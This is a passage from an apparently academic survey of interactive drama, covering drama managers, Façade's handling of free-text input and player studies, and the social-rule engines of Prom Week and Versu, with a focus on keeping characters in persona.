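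New plans take too long to compute while a player waits, so before play begins the system finds the actions that could break the plan at each point and stores its responses in a table. Each replacement story needs its own table, because the player may break that story too. According to Young and Riedl, the planner weighs the computation a new plan needs against the damage an intervention does to the player's sense of control. In their example of an intervention, a reactor dial jams just as the player is about to cause a meltdown.

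The system can block a player's action once, for example by jamming a dial, without arousing suspicion. Harris imagines a player who besieges a castle, captures its lord and tries to kill him, but the system makes every swing of the sword miss because the plot needs the lord alive. The player has wasted a great deal of effort that the system could have redirected much earlier. Harris proposes having another program guess the player's plan from the actions so far, so that the system can change the story before the player does something that would break the plot. If a stranded crew starts repairing its spaceship when the plot needs it to explore the planet, the system can steer the crew away from the repairs or work the repairs into the story.

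### Reasons for what characters do

Jones's colleague has a good reason to seize his wrist, but suppose the player has spent the whole scene insulting the colleague. Harris's system allows any action that threatens no causal link, and insults threaten none unless the author has made a later step depend on the colleague's goodwill. The system would therefore have him save Jones as promptly as if they were old friends, which might suit a forgiving character but not a bitter one.

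Weyhrauch's method has a similar gap. The manager loses 4 points when the widow recites her alibi unasked, but in Nelson and Mateas's scheme such penalties reflect how likely the player is to notice the manipulation. An act that made no sense for the widow would carry only a small penalty if the player was unlikely to find it suspicious. Their evaluation function has a feature called motivation, but it concerns the player's thinking. Finding a lens in the puzzle box counts as motivated if the player already knows that the telescope lacks one. No feature measures whether the shopkeeper has a reason to open the box.

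Riedl and Young, in *Character-Focused Narrative Generation for Execution in Virtual Worlds*, describe plot coherence and character believability as conflicting goals. A plot is coherent if its events appear to lead towards its outcome. An ordinary planner is good at this because it works backwards from the ending, adding whatever steps will make the necessary conditions true. If the mystery must end with the widow's arrest, and the detective needs the ticket to arrest her, the shortest plan may be for the widow to hand it to him. That plan is causally sound, but it gives her no reason to incriminate herself.

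*Narrative Planning* (Riedl and Young, 2010) presents IPOCL, a planner that also has to explain what characters do. It finds goals that would account for their actions and adds structure to the plan to show why they adopted those goals. For the widow to give up the ticket, the plan would need a goal that this serves, such as saving her son from a murder charge, and an event that leads her to adopt it, such as learning that the police suspect him. Riedl and Young found that audiences understood characters' intentions better from IPOCL's plans than from a conventional planner's.

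That is good evidence that the added structure makes characters easier to understand, but it comes from finished stories that no player has disturbed. A motive is also much less than a persona. Many mothers would give up the ticket to save a son, but one might slam it on the table while another left it where the detective was sure to look. For Loyall, personality is largely a matter of such differences. Unless the author has ruled it out, a planner that needs the ticket to change hands could also make the character a devoted mother when the author had in mind a woman who never cared for her children.

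### The players these systems imagined

The simulated player used to test search and learning has no aims or feelings about the characters. Its behavior also depends on how finely the author has divided the plot. Nelson and Mateas point out that if one conversation is a single plot point and another is ten, the model gives each of the ten the same probability as the entire first conversation. The simulated player is then far more likely to pursue the second conversation, whether or not a person would find it interesting.

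Nelson and colleagues describe another way the player model can go wrong. A player who finds a key may never unlock the door if it is in a dark corner where she doesn't see it. A model made only of plot points doesn't represent where the door is, so it could reasonably predict that she will unlock it soon after finding the key. The researchers planned to try their managers on dozens of people and see which sequences of events resulted. That would test the player model, but not whether the author's function captured what makes a story good. To test the function, Nelson and Mateas had proposed finding out whether players thought the managed game was better.

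Mediation looks for every available action that could break the plan, so it doesn't have to predict what a player will probably do. This works only if the player acts through a known set of commands whose effects the author has declared. Shooting, locking and grabbing fit this requirement well. A sentence typed to another character might comfort him or give away a secret, and the system can't check it against the plan until something has turned it into one of those effects. Mateas and Stern had to deal with typed sentences in *Façade*, whose manager builds the story from small prewritten units called beats.

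In *Drama Management and Player Modeling for Interactive Fiction Games*, Sharma, Ontañón and colleagues evaluated a drama manager that used players' feedback to adapt the story to them in a playable version of *Anchorhead*. Because this was a different kind of manager from those in the earlier tests, even a good result would not show whether the random player used in those tests was a fair substitute for a person. Someone would have to run the same managers with people and with the simulated player, and check whether the managers ranked in the same order.

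## Façade: two authored characters facing free text

*Façade* is a one-act interactive drama about a marriage that is falling apart. The player visits Grace and Trip, college friends she hasn't seen for a long time, and each of them soon tries to win her over. She can walk around their apartment, pick things up, hug or kiss either of them, and type anything at any time, up to about eight words at once. Grace and Trip answer with lines that actors recorded in advance. In *Writing Façade*, Mateas and Stern (2008) report that more than 150,000 people downloaded the game after its release in July 2005. They also estimate that the program fails to understand the player about 30 per cent of the time, so how the couple respond to input it can't interpret matters a great deal.

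### From typed text to a performance

No script can contain a reply to every possible sentence, so *Façade* first reduces the player's text to one or more of about 30 discourse acts, such as agreeing, praising, flirting or referring to an object in the room. *Natural Language Understanding in Façade* (Mateas and Stern, 2004) explains the rules that do this. If the player types "Hello Grace", one rule finds "hello" and records a greeting, another finds "grace" and records the character, and a third combines them into a greeting addressed to Grace. Other rules handle about 1,000 idioms, which Mateas and Stern chose from about 9,000 phrases because they suited the drama. When a rule recognises "fat chance" as disagreement, it deletes the words so that no other rule can match their literal meaning.

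The rules ignore tone, most grammar and most of the literal meaning, and they are deliberately permissive. Stricter rules would make fewer mistakes, but the characters would answer much more of what players type with some version of "huh?" Mateas and Stern thought it more interesting for Grace and Trip to find some meaning in a sentence, even if it was occasionally the wrong one.

Next, sets of rules called contexts compete to propose a reaction. Each beat has its own context, and more general contexts take over when none of its rules apply. In the beat where Trip offers the player a martini, "yes", "thanks", "sweet!" and a hug are four different discourse acts, but the beat's context treats them all as agreeing with Trip. It has no rule for divorce, so if the player mentions it, a general context proposes a short exchange in which the couple let slip how they feel about it. Trip then says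 "About those drinks…" and the beat continues.

Mateas and Stern's usual example of a line the program can interpret is "Grace isn't telling the truth", which it classifies as criticism. If the player types this while Trip is recommending martinis, the drinks context has reactions to agreement, refusal and orders for particular drinks, but none to criticism of Grace, so a general context supplies one. The program interrupts Trip as soon as the script allows, and the couple perform the reaction. The criticism may also change a running score of whose side the player is on. This score is zero-sum between the spouses, so criticism of Grace would count in Trip's favour. If Trip had not made his main point before the interruption, he goes back and makes it in different words.

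Even here, the program has no record of what Grace might be lying about, or of whether her friend is attacking her or worrying about her. Mateas and Stern list "Grace is lying" under a different act, that of explaining the social situation, so two sentences that mean the same thing could get different replies.

A misread line goes through the same steps. *Evaluating a Conversation-Centered Interactive Drama* (Mehta, Dow and colleagues, 2007) describes an example from the logs. A player noticed sticky notes on the wall above the couple's work table and typed "What's with the sticky notes?" The program classified this as a greeting to Trip, probably because a rule for phrases like "what's up" matched the opening words. It should have recorded a reference to work, since Grace and Trip are colleagues at an advertising agency and fight about it. The later steps received only the wrong act, so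 they could only choose a response suited to a greeting.

### Choosing beats and coordinating the couple

*Integrating Plot, Character and Natural Language Processing in the Interactive Drama Façade* (Mateas and Stern, 2003) describes how the drama manager chooses the next beat when one ends. The manager excludes beats it has already used and those whose preconditions are false, then keeps the ones with the highest priority. It scores each remaining beat by how closely it would follow a planned curve of rising and falling tension. If tension is now *T*, the target is *T*\* and *n* beats remain to reach it, the ideal change per beat is (*T*\* − *T*)/*n*. A beat that would change tension by *d* scores exp(−|(*T*\* − *T*)/*n* − *d*|). The manager multiplies each score by a weight the author has set and picks a beat at random, with probability proportional to the result.

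Suppose, with invented numbers, that tension is 4 and should reach 10 in three beats, so the ideal rise is 2 per beat. A quarrel about a holiday in Italy that raises tension by 2 scores 1. A quarrel about redecorating that raises it by 1 scores 0.37, and a phone call that lowers it by 1 scores 0.05. With equal weights, the manager picks Italy about 71 per cent of the time and redecorating about 26 per cent. If the player has been asking about the furniture, and the author has doubled the weight of redecorating for that case, its chance rises to 41 per cent.

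This manager looks only one beat ahead, unlike Weyhrauch's, and doesn't predict what the player will do. It also has only 27 beats to choose from, of which a player sees about 15 in a game. In 2003 Mateas and Stern had expected to have about 200. Most of the beats don't depend on one another, so the couple can fight about Italy before or after they fight about redecorating. The beats can occur in thousands of orders, but few of the resulting stories differ in any way that matters.

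The arrangement does keep the characters consistent. A planner might make a widow hand over incriminating evidence to advance the plot, but a beat in *Façade* contains only things its authors thought Grace and Trip would do. The drama manager can bring up a quarrel at an awkward time without making either of them act out of character.

Inside a beat, the couple perform short exchanges of one to five lines, which Mateas and Stern call joint dialogue behaviours. Each exchange is a pair of small programs, one for Grace and one for Trip, written in ABL, the successor to the Oz Project's Hap. ABL starts the two programs together, so Grace can roll her eyes at the right moment in Trip's boast. Meanwhile, each character also continues a separate activity, such as sipping a drink or fiddling with a toy.

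Mateas and Stern wrote most exchanges in several versions for different levels of tension and different player loyalties. If the evening is calm and the player hasn't taken Grace's side, Trip brags that everybody loves his drinks. If the player has been siding with Grace, he becomes over-earnest and a bit desperate. If the player is still siding with Grace once tension has risen, he offers a cocktail of his own invention called Grace's Inner Soul, made of "chardonnay, bitters, and lots of ice". His mood and his manners towards his wife change a lot, but in every version he uses drinks to impress people. Mateas and Stern wrote this continuity into the lines, whereas Qi and colleagues' identity score is meant to check for it after a reply has been written.

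### Five ways to survive a bad input

Mateas and Stern expected many misunderstandings and designed the couple around them. *Structuring Content in the Façade Interactive Drama Architecture* (Mateas and Stern, 2005) describes Grace and Trip as self-absorbed "by design", so that they can believably ignore a remark the program can't handle. Because there are two of them, they can keep fighting with each other if the player stops making sense. The program also has five kinds of response, and it moves to the later ones as the earlier ones run out or the player's behaviour gets worse.

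The best kind of response is a specific reaction. Sensitive topics such as sex, divorce or the brass bull that Trip's lover gave him have three levels of response, each revealing more than the last. Grace and Trip stay in character here because someone has written what they would say. But there are few of these reactions, and the characters never repeat a line because, according to Mehta and colleagues, repetition immediately destroys their believability.

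When the player keeps alluding to a topic and no specific reaction to it is available, Grace and Trip use a specific deflection, which responds to the topic but goes no deeper. This suits a couple pretending that nothing is wrong. A player who gets a vague answer about their sex life has no reason to suspect that the game has run out of written material, because Grace and Trip would probably be vague about it anyway.

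A player who brings up the same topic several times in a short period triggers a "push-too-far" reaction. The spouse who is sensitive about the topic gets angry and may decide that the player has sided with the other spouse. Any host would eventually lose patience with such a guest, so the anger hides the program's lack of further material. The anger also discourages the player from raising the topic again.

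When Grace and Trip have no better response, they fall back on a generic deflection, such as "Uh huh… Anyway…", and carry on with the story. The line can't be wrong about what the player typed, whether it was a question, a compliment or nonsense, because it makes no claim about it. It can still be rude, but that is acceptable for these two characters.

The last resort is to throw the player out. Knickmeyer and Mateas (2005) note in *Preliminary Evaluation of the Interactive Drama Facade* that this happens to players who are socially inappropriate too often, and the digital-literature archive NT2 gives repeatedly kissing Grace or Trip as an example. Trip doesn't have to understand why a guest is behaving this way to make her leave, so expulsion keeps him in character, but it ends the story.

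All these responses come from a fixed stock of recorded lines, which helps keep Grace and Trip in character, much as a fixed set of behaviours did for Wolf. Grace may give an irrelevant answer, whereas Zhao Dali gave a relevant answer about the ketchup that a man of his time could not have given.

### How often the program fails

The estimate of 30 per cent comes from informal observation. Stern (2007), in *New Interactive Drama in the Works (Part 3)*, reviewed records of people's games and judged about a third of the responses satisfying, a third fair and a third frustrating. He attributed only a third of the fair and frustrating responses, or roughly 20 per cent of all inputs, to misunderstanding. He thought most of the rest, about 40 per cent of inputs, fell short because the authors hadn't written enough material for Grace and Trip to respond well, even though the program had interpreted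 the player correctly. Stern says he hadn't measured any of this precisely.

Mehta and colleagues did measure the first step, by checking how the program had classified every sentence in their logs.

| What the program did | Example | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Found a suitable act | "Grace, how are you" became a greeting to Grace | 73% |
| Found the wrong act | "What's with the sticky notes?" became a greeting to Trip | 9% |
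| Found no act | "Grace, needs to feel loved" produced nothing | 7% |
| Found opposite acts | "No, it is fine" became both agreement and disagreement | 3% |
| Failed because of typing | "you are rigth", or a sentence split over two entries | 5% |

The shares add up to 97 per cent, so between 24 and 27 per cent of inputs failed, a little below the informal estimate. The standard for success was low, though. A sentence counted as understood if the program picked a suitable act from a list of about 30, no matter how much of its meaning was lost.

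### What players made of it

Knickmeyer and Mateas studied eight players, aged 24 to 38, with minimal to considerable experience of games. Each played once, watched a recording while explaining what they had been thinking, and then played again. The researchers labelled every comment and looked for patterns in what followed an inappropriate reply.

The researchers found three kinds of response to odd replies. All eight players reacted at least once with feelings about the character. Sometimes they were irritated, but the researchers counted this as a good sign because the irritation was with Trip's personality and not with the software. Four players learned something new about the couple's past from a misplaced reply and began to pursue it. Six changed their tactics, usually because they realised the program had failed and wanted to get the response they had hoped for.

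That last pattern shows that most of the players saw through the performance at some point. They kept playing anyway, and six of the eight said they had enjoyed playing and would like to play again. Knickmeyer and Mateas conclude that failures led to emotion or curiosity more often than to a loss of engagement. Their counts don't establish this, because a player counted as doing something "at least once" may have done it after one failure or after ten.

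In the second game, players spent more effort on strategy. They had also learned what sort of thing to type, which raised the ratio of appropriate to inappropriate replies from the characters. Any failure rate for *Façade* therefore depends partly on how experienced its players are.

Mehta and colleagues could compare what players thought had happened with what the program had recorded. They recruited twelve people in Atlanta, half of them women, through Craigslist and local gaming forums. Each played three versions: the original with a keyboard, a desktop version in which they spoke and a hidden person did the speech recognition, and an augmented-reality version that placed the couple in a physical room. A researcher noted any moment that looked like a breakdown, and after each game the player watched those moments on video and described how they had interpreted each one. These interviews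 produced 13 hours of commentary. Breakdowns did not differ significantly between versions, so the researchers combined the results, although twelve people would have been too few to reveal a modest difference.

In one game, Trip snapped "The way you keep talking about italy, damn", and the player protested at having mentioned it only once. A push-too-far reaction had apparently fired too early. But the player later explained that Italy must bring back bad memories for Trip, and that something "atrocious" must have happened there. This was a good guess, since the story includes a second honeymoon in Italy that Trip tried to force Grace to enjoy. Other players decided that the couple were listening to each other, or didn't want to admit certain things about themselves. Players often came up with such explanations after deflections and push-too-far reactions, as the game's designers had intended,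 and the researchers found examples for every type of misreading in the table.

### When the explanation doesn't work

Players were much less forgiving when a character told them what they had supposedly said. One player suggested that the couple might want to talk in private. The program's closest concept was "not communicative", so Grace replied indignantly that she was being accused of this, and the player couldn't see the connection. Whenever such approximate understanding caused a noticeable break, the character had stated the program's interpretation. A train-booking system should repeat what it has understood so that the customer can correct it, but when Grace does this, the player finds out how little the program understood.

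It was worse when the program reversed a player's meaning. Grace said she would return most of her new furniture, and a player who liked it asked "Why would you do that?" Grace answered that she had been waiting for someone to say so, and praised the player's honesty about her decorating. Mehta and colleagues traced such reversals to sentences that the program had classified as two opposite acts. It then used the negative one, because conflict is better for the drama. Players were frustrated to hear their opinions reversed.

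A third problem arose even when the program classified the text correctly. One player began typing "ok" in reply to Trip, but before she had finished, Grace said "you blame me for all this, don't you?" The program took the "ok" as an answer to Grace, which meant the player had blamed Grace for the failed marriage. This kind of error happened in only 1 per cent of turns, but it caused large breaks like this one.

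How much a player minds therefore depends little on how much the program understood. The program understood nothing in 7 per cent of inputs, but these caused much smaller breaks than the 3 per cent in which it found opposite acts. Mehta and colleagues suggest that it should ignore the player whenever it finds opposite acts. The program would then count as understanding even less, but Grace would no longer congratulate players on opinions they don't hold. The researchers note that another study would be needed to see whether players preferred the result.

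If a player types 20 sentences in a game and each has an independent 3 per cent chance of producing opposite acts, there is a 46 per cent chance that at least one will. In *EP 8.6*, Wardrip-Fruin (2008) writes that failures seemed to him less frequent than 30 per cent, thanks to the deflections. Yet every time he played in the way he thought the authors expected, some normal remark got such a strange response that he began thinking about the software.

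### Technical failures and perceived failures

These studies show that technical failures and perceived failures can occur separately. A technical failure occurs when the program's classification doesn't match what the player meant, and a perceived failure occurs when the player can't make sense of the reply as something Grace or Trip would say. A player may accept a deflection of a sentence that the program failed to classify correctly. She may also feel ignored when the program classified her sentence correctly but the authors had written no answer. Stern says that players can't easily tell these causes apart.

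As at the bus station, a character's score depends on who evaluates it. A researcher with the program's logs would find fault with the responses to about a quarter of the inputs. A player would probably find fault with fewer, because she can attribute some of the bad responses to the couple's personalities. A judge model that reads only the transcript might score the character either way, depending on how readily it makes up reasons for what the characters do. If the question is whether the character would respond properly to a sincere request for help, a player's satisfaction with "Uh huh… Anyway…" shouldn't count as a success.

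Mehta and colleagues don't say how many of the technical failures players noticed. Their method wasn't designed to find out, because the interviews covered only moments that had looked unusual to a researcher. A failure that neither the player nor the researcher noticed would have been in the logs but not in the interviews. The study is good evidence that players sometimes explain failures away, but it doesn't show whether they do so for most failures.

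### People in place of the language rules

Another way to find out how much the language rules matter is to replace them with a person. Dow, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Eliza meets the Wizard-of-Oz*, did this during a three-month gallery installation. Visitors wore a headset and spoke to life-size versions of Grace and Trip. An operator hidden nearby could either type what the visitor said and let the program interpret it, or choose the discourse act from a menu. The nine operators were women aged 19 to 23, mostly studying art-related subjects, and none had done anything similar before. The researchers analysed logs of 140 games and interviewed the operators and 33 visitors.

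The operators typed for 84 per cent of the time because typing was easier to learn, although they later preferred the menu. One operator typed "hell" instead of "hello", and the couple reacted as if the visitor were upset. With the menu, an average game contained 30.5 discourse acts, compared with 20.8 when the program did the interpreting. The mix of acts was similar, except that the program identified agreement about twice as often, at 30.1 per cent of acts against 15.8. Dow and colleagues attribute this to the program's tendency to add agreement to more specific meanings.

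The operators were supposed to interpret what the visitors did, but some of the additional acts were the operators' own moves in the game. One operator brought up therapy during lulls to help passive visitors along. Another selected a reference to sex in the hope that "some big explosive thing would happen". A third chose an act opposing Trip, who then threw the visitor out.

The interviews with visitors revealed no major differences between the two methods, and most visitors didn't suspect that a person was involved. One had told Grace that she sounded stressed, thought the computer had heard "depressed", and asked whether the voice recognition was at fault, although there was none. If the language rules had been the main cause of visitors' difficulties, a human interpreter should have made a visible difference, so the result fits Stern's view that the shortage of written material was the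 bigger problem. The support is weak, however, because the operators decided when to use each method and switched between them in 44 of the 140 games, and because interviews don't precisely measure how well a conversation went.

The most useful result for persona stability is that none of the nine amateurs who ran the drama over three months could make Grace or Trip speak out of character, though they had different ideas of fun. The operators controlled only the interpretation of what the visitor did, while the program controlled the characters. In the Oz Project's bus station, by contrast, trained actors had to supply the characters themselves. Dow and colleagues considered letting operators set the couple's emotions directly. They thought this would be more engaging but warned that consistency would suffer because the personalities would then depend on the operators.

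One operator at the gallery said that most visitors were polite and rather distant, a few acted surprised, and others were blunt, and that the blunt ones were usually those thrown out early. Among Knickmeyer and Mateas's players, some tried to steer the couple towards a particular outcome, while others behaved as they would at a real friend's home. A blunt player meets more of the angry reactions and may never reach the end, so two groups of players could give the same characters quite different scores.

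### How far the finding goes

The first two studies included 20 players in total, and Mateas was an author of both, as well as of the gallery study. If four out of eight players show a pattern, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all players who would do so runs from about 16 to 84 per cent. One clear case is enough to show that players do explain failures through the characters' personalities, but the samples are too small to establish how common this is or which players are most likely to do it.

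A more serious limit is that Grace and Trip's lapses are unusually easy to excuse. They are upset, evasive and wrapped up in each other, so a reply that ignores the guest is good characterisation, though it would be a persona failure in an attentive character. If a player asks a game pharmacist known for her patience how many tablets to give his sick daughter, and she says "Uh huh… Anyway…", her answer is both useless and out of character. Players of *Façade* also have no task to complete, so a missed remark rarely has consequences for them. The finding should carry over to other self-centred characters in stories without fixed goals, but there is much less reason to expect it to hold for helpers.

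Some players don't want to explain the failures away. Mateas and Stern say they wrote their language rules for things people would naturally type during the story, not for those who want to see what ludicrous sentences the characters will respond to. PC Gamer's *Years later, Façade's groundbreaking AI lives on through bad YouTube jokes* describes the game as "ripe for abuse". Wardrip-Fruin quotes a player who otherwise behaved normally but would say nothing except "Brains!!" When he answered the telephone, Trip's mother didn't recognise his voice and decided she had the wrong number, but Grace and Trip mostly carried on with their evening.

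The couple stayed entirely in character under extreme pressure from the player, which by one standard is strong persona stability, but they did so mainly by not registering what the player did. A real couple, however absorbed in their own problems, would eventually ask what was wrong with their friend. This player had no interest in finding a psychological reason why they didn't, because the joke depended on their failure to notice. A reply that a cooperative player would accept could fail with this one. None of the three studies reports separate results for people who were trying to break the scene.

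### The work behind twenty minutes

A game of *Façade* lasts about 20 minutes and uses at most a quarter of the material. In *Behind Façade*, an interview with both authors, Mateas explains that a small apartment with few objects and only two characters forced them to make the interaction deep. The game still needed about 2,500 joint dialogue behaviours, each 40 to 200 lines of code. For the drinks beat alone, the authors planned six versions of the dialogue, one for each combination of two tension levels and three states of the player's loyalty. They merged some of these, leaving four, and then wrote several alternative wordings for most lines.

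Mateas and Stern estimated that the writing and staging took about three person-years. In a comment on Wardrip-Fruin's chapter, Stern later counted six person-years for the whole project, with less than two spent on creating the beats and the rest on building the system and learning to use it. If 20 minutes is a quarter of the material, there are about 80 minutes of it, and each minute took one person roughly one to two weeks. Stern says the language rules took only about eight person-weeks, though Dow and colleagues say the parser took a year.

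Richard Evans, a game developer who was then leading the AI work on *The Sims 3*, commented on the same chapter that the industry's most common complaint about *Façade* was that it offered too little drama for so much writing. He blamed the decision to script the couple's performances together and thought that more autonomous characters would produce new situations without an author writing each one. Stern agreed that the complaint was partly true but disagreed that the joint scripting was the cause.

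They also disagreed about typed text. Evans argued that it leads players to expect more than the program can deliver, so they are impressed for a few minutes and then disappointed. He preferred menus, with 50 or more choices if necessary, because the program would understand every choice. Stern replied that a player can do several things at once in ordinary language. If Grace has just suggested mineral water, a player who types "martinis are gross" refers to the drinks, criticises Trip and agrees with Grace. Evans answered that an author could also attach several discourse acts to a menu choice.

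## Versu and Prom Week: writing characters as explicit social rules

Most game studios already used menus of the kind Evans preferred. These menus usually come from a dialogue tree, a branching script in which the player picks one of a few written lines, the character gives the matching reply, and a new menu appears. A character in a tree stays consistent because a writer composes every reply knowing exactly what the player and the character have said so far.

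The amount of writing needed for that guarantee grows quickly. If the player has three choices at each step and every choice leads somewhere new, a conversation of five steps needs 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 replies, and one of ten steps needs 88,572. Writers can save work by letting branches rejoin. If all the branches rejoin after every step, five steps need only 15 replies, but the character can't hold an early insult against the player later. *So, Do We Need This Parser Thing Anyway?* (Short, 2010) describes the same dilemma in Choose Your Own Adventure books, where the page number is the only record of what the reader has done. A computer game can also store earlier choices, but someone still has to write the lines that depend on them.

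A dialogue tree can't handle free text, because a question nobody foresaw matches none of its branches. The writer could add a branch for "anything else", but its reply would be much like *Façade*'s generic deflection, because it couldn't depend on what the player had said. *Prom Week* and *Versu* keep the menu but replace the tree with rules about how people treat one another.

### Adding up reasons in *Prom Week*

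*Prom Week* (2012) follows 18 high-school students in the week before their final dance. The player, who isn't one of the students, picks two of them and chooses something for the first to try with the second, such as flirting or starting a feud. The developers compare this to the physics in the puzzle game *Angry Birds*, where general rules allow many solutions that nobody scripted (Expressive Intelligence Studio, *Prom Week*, 2011).

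*Social Story Worlds With Comme il Faut* (McCoy, Treanor and colleagues, 2014) describes the game's engine, which gives each student permanent traits, such as being witty, and temporary statuses, such as being embarrassed. The engine also tracks friendships, feelings, tastes and past events. It has more than 5,000 rules, each with a weight and a condition based on these facts. To calculate how willing a student is to try a particular act, the engine adds up the weights of all the rules whose conditions are true. It uses a similar sum to decide whether the other student accepts.

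In one of their examples, Simon has a crush on his friend Naomi, and the player has him ask her out. The facts below come from that example, but the weights are invented for illustration.

| Fact | Simon's willingness to ask | Naomi's willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|
| He has a crush on her | +5 | |
| He recently mistook a request for homework help for a romantic advance | −3 | −3 |
| He is oblivious | +3 | |
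| They are friends | +1 | +1 |
| She has little romantic feeling for him | | −4 |
| She is popular and he isn't | | −3 |
| Total | +6 | −9 |

Suppose a student accepts if the total is above zero. Naomi refuses, and the program looks for the most specific written scene that fits the facts. Because she and Simon are friends, it finds one in which she lets him down kindly.

If the player makes Simon popular and enough time passes for his mistake to stop counting, Naomi's total rises to −3 and she still refuses. If she then grows fond of him, the total reaches +1 and she accepts. The program can list her reasons for changing her mind, whereas nobody could list Zhao Dali's when he decided that training was worthwhile after all.

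The engine also defines "out of character" exactly. For each pair of students, the menu offers the five acts that the first most wants to try with the second. The player can spend limited points to make a student do something further down the list, which McCoy and colleagues describe as making characters behave out of character. This definition compares an act only with the rules, so if an author gave Naomi the wrong weights, she could follow them perfectly and still seem out of character to players.

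Students' traits in *Prom Week* never change, because the engine was meant for short stories. Every student also immediately learns everything that happens, so the game could not include the smuggler who lies to a customs officer.

### Characters and situations in *Versu*

*Versu* was a text game for the iPad that Richard Evans and the interactive fiction writer Emily Short released in 2013. The player takes the part of one character, at a Regency dinner party for example, and chooses actions from a menu. Short (2013) explains in *Versu and Jane Austen* that they began with Austen because her characters live by precisely defined manners that modern readers still recognise.

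*Versu* (Evans and Short, 2014) separates social practices from characters. A social practice is a recurring situation, such as a meal, a conversation or a flirtation. Several can run at once, and each provides possible acts for the characters taking part. To choose a character's next act, the program carries out each possible act in its simulated world, adds up how well the result satisfies the character's desires, and then undoes the act. The character performs the act with the highest score.

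Brown, a rakish poet, likes annoying upper-class men and gains 20 points for each one he annoys. Suppose he also loses 50 points for bad manners (an invented figure) and that praising the soup scores 0. If two upper-class men are at the table, a remark that insults them both scores 40 − 50 = −10, so he praises the soup. If there are three, insulting them all scores 60 − 50 = 10, so he does that instead. His desires are the same at both dinners, but someone who compared only his behaviour might think his personality had changed.

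This division lets authors move a character from one story to another. In *Façade*, making cocktails is written specifically for Trip, so replacing him would mean rewriting most of his scenes. In *Versu*, the practice needs only a host, who could be Mr Darcy or Mr Collins. The character brings desires, a personal way of doing things (Brown swaggers, Lady Catherine hobbles) and a story arc that refers only to facts about that character. According to 50 Years of Text Games' *A Family Supper*, the developers' examples included Darth Vader as the boss in an office comedy, although this would have needed extra writing to work well.

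So an author can specify much of a persona without mentioning any particular scene, by saying what a character wants and how they try to get it. But the persona may not show in every scene. Evans and Short found that characters with very different desires behave alike when they have only a few acts to choose from. At a dinner where the guests can only eat or drink, the poet and the clergyman would be hard to tell apart. Similarly, a scripted scene can reveal a language model's persona only if different characters would have reason to act differently in it.

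The separation has limits. In *Versu* (Short, 2013), an article on how the conversations work, Evans explains that characters usually take turns and keep to the topic because the program gives these norms a lot of weight. An author could remove the norms to create a character who interrupts or talks at random, but this usually confused players instead of conveying a personality. Players apparently recognise a character as rude only when the character seems to know the rules and have a reason to break them.

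The same article recounts that while testing the game, Evans couldn't understand why a doctor he had never spoken to was rude to him. After much debugging, he found that he had been mean to the butler, who had gossiped about him in the kitchen. The doctor was consistent, but looked as arbitrary as the Woggles had because the reason for his rudeness was hidden. The released game let players tap a character's portrait to see the character's mood and the reason for it.

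*Versu* also includes rude acts in the player's menu, and the other characters notice them. In one game that 50 Years of Text Games describes, the player has a drunken Elizabeth Bennet belch at dinner. Mr Quinn tells her to pull herself together, and his wife then criticises him for being too harsh. These hosts respond to bad behaviour and to each other's responses, whereas Grace and Trip mostly ignored the guest who said only "Brains!!".

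Characters run by the program can change their moods, opinions and relationships, but only a character controlled by a person can choose to act against its own desires. Evans and Short think true transformation happens when someone sets aside an old desire or acts against it, so they accept that the program's characters will stay in supporting roles. This limit gives the characters strong persona stability, but it rules out some of the growth the Oz group wanted.

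### The work of writing rules

In *Prom Week Authoring*, Aaron Reed calculates how much dialogue the game needed. It had 12 main kinds of social change, such as starting to date or becoming enemies. One student initiated the change and another could accept or reject it, so the game needed at least 24 scenes. Writing a separate version for each of the 18 students would have raised the total to 432. These scenes would all have been bland, because the writer of a break-up scene doesn't know why the couple are separating. If the scene mentions an affair and nobody has had one, it contradicts the story.

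The writers therefore attached conditions to their scenes. A scene about cheating can appear only if someone has cheated, and a character can bring up the incident in a later quarrel because the program keeps a record of it. Nobody had to mark a scene as suitable for shy Kate, since the program chooses scenes based on her traits and circumstances. The rules let one scene serve many pairs of characters, but the game still needed writers. The team wrote nearly a thousand scenes, and Reed's *Quantum Authoring for "Prom Week"* (2012) mentions as many as eight writers at a time.

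Evans and Short report that a 20-minute *Versu* episode took one to two months to write, and less than a week once they had a tool for writing in a format like a play script. *Façade*, which lasts about as long, took more than three years, but much of that time went into building its engine, and *Versu* had no animation or recorded speech to produce. Evans and Short also compare their 1,000-odd actions with *Façade*'s 30 discourse acts. Those 30 acts are categories for interpreting the player, so a fairer comparison would be with the 2,500 exchanges that Grace and Trip can perform.

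*Versu* had more than 300 desires, and Evans and Short call balancing them "difficult and unrewarding", even with a tool that showed the reasons for every score. To find anomalies, their testing program ran hundreds of games at once with the computer playing every part.

50 Years of Text Games describes several faults during development. Some characters wanted company while others disliked crowds, and they occasionally chased one another around the mansion because no arrangement suited everyone. At first the program stored conversation topics in rooms, so a character could walk into an empty room and resume a discussion that had ended long before. In another game, a player's debutante exchanged a look with a footman over dinner and later became secretly engaged to him. Short had not planned for this and decided to add special rules for romances with servants.

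One problem arises when the guests in a murder mystery find the body. Other practices, such as a flirtation, may still be running and would normally keep suggesting acts. Evans and Short therefore made the discovery suppress every other practice, but they found this too crude, because a guest should still be able to weep for someone she loved. They wanted a shared mood of shock that would allow grief and rule out flirting, but did not know how to program it.

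Without the suppression, a guest could flirt over the corpse while following his desires exactly. His persona would be intact, but he would not understand what had just happened. A checklist of his traits would miss this failure, and might even give him a higher score for flirting so consistently.

### What the players' records show

McCoy and colleagues examined 263 complete playthroughs of Simon's story and found no two alike. This is good evidence of variety, although players choosing at random would also have produced very few identical games. The researchers did not test whether the students stayed in character, and the variety of playthroughs doesn't show that they did.

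They also wanted to know whether people played with a purpose. Simon's story has five goals, such as finding him a girlfriend or boyfriend, and players achieved an average of 2.32. Players made some progress towards a goal in all but one playthrough. This suggests that people could work out how the students would react, although the study gives no figure for random play to compare this with.

They also argue, less convincingly, that players were choosing deliberately, since they used only 11 of at least 100 possible opening moves. The 100 comes from counting each act separately for every pair of students, but the chart of players' moves combines all uses of the same act. The 11 should be compared with the game's 39 kinds of act, which makes the concentration much less striking.

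There is even less evidence about *Versu*. Evans and Short ran no controlled experiments and cite good reviews and app-store ratings. *50 Years of Text Games* quotes a reviewer who struggled to tell what a player could influence, and Graham Nelson, who worked on the writing tool, thought players typically appreciated the simulation only on a second playthrough. The owner, Linden Lab, cancelled the project in 2014, and its games no longer run on current iPads. *Praxish* (Dameris, Hernandez Roman and Kreminski, 2023) begins to rebuild the system from published descriptions, which could let other researchers test the design.

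### Stability or protection from pressure

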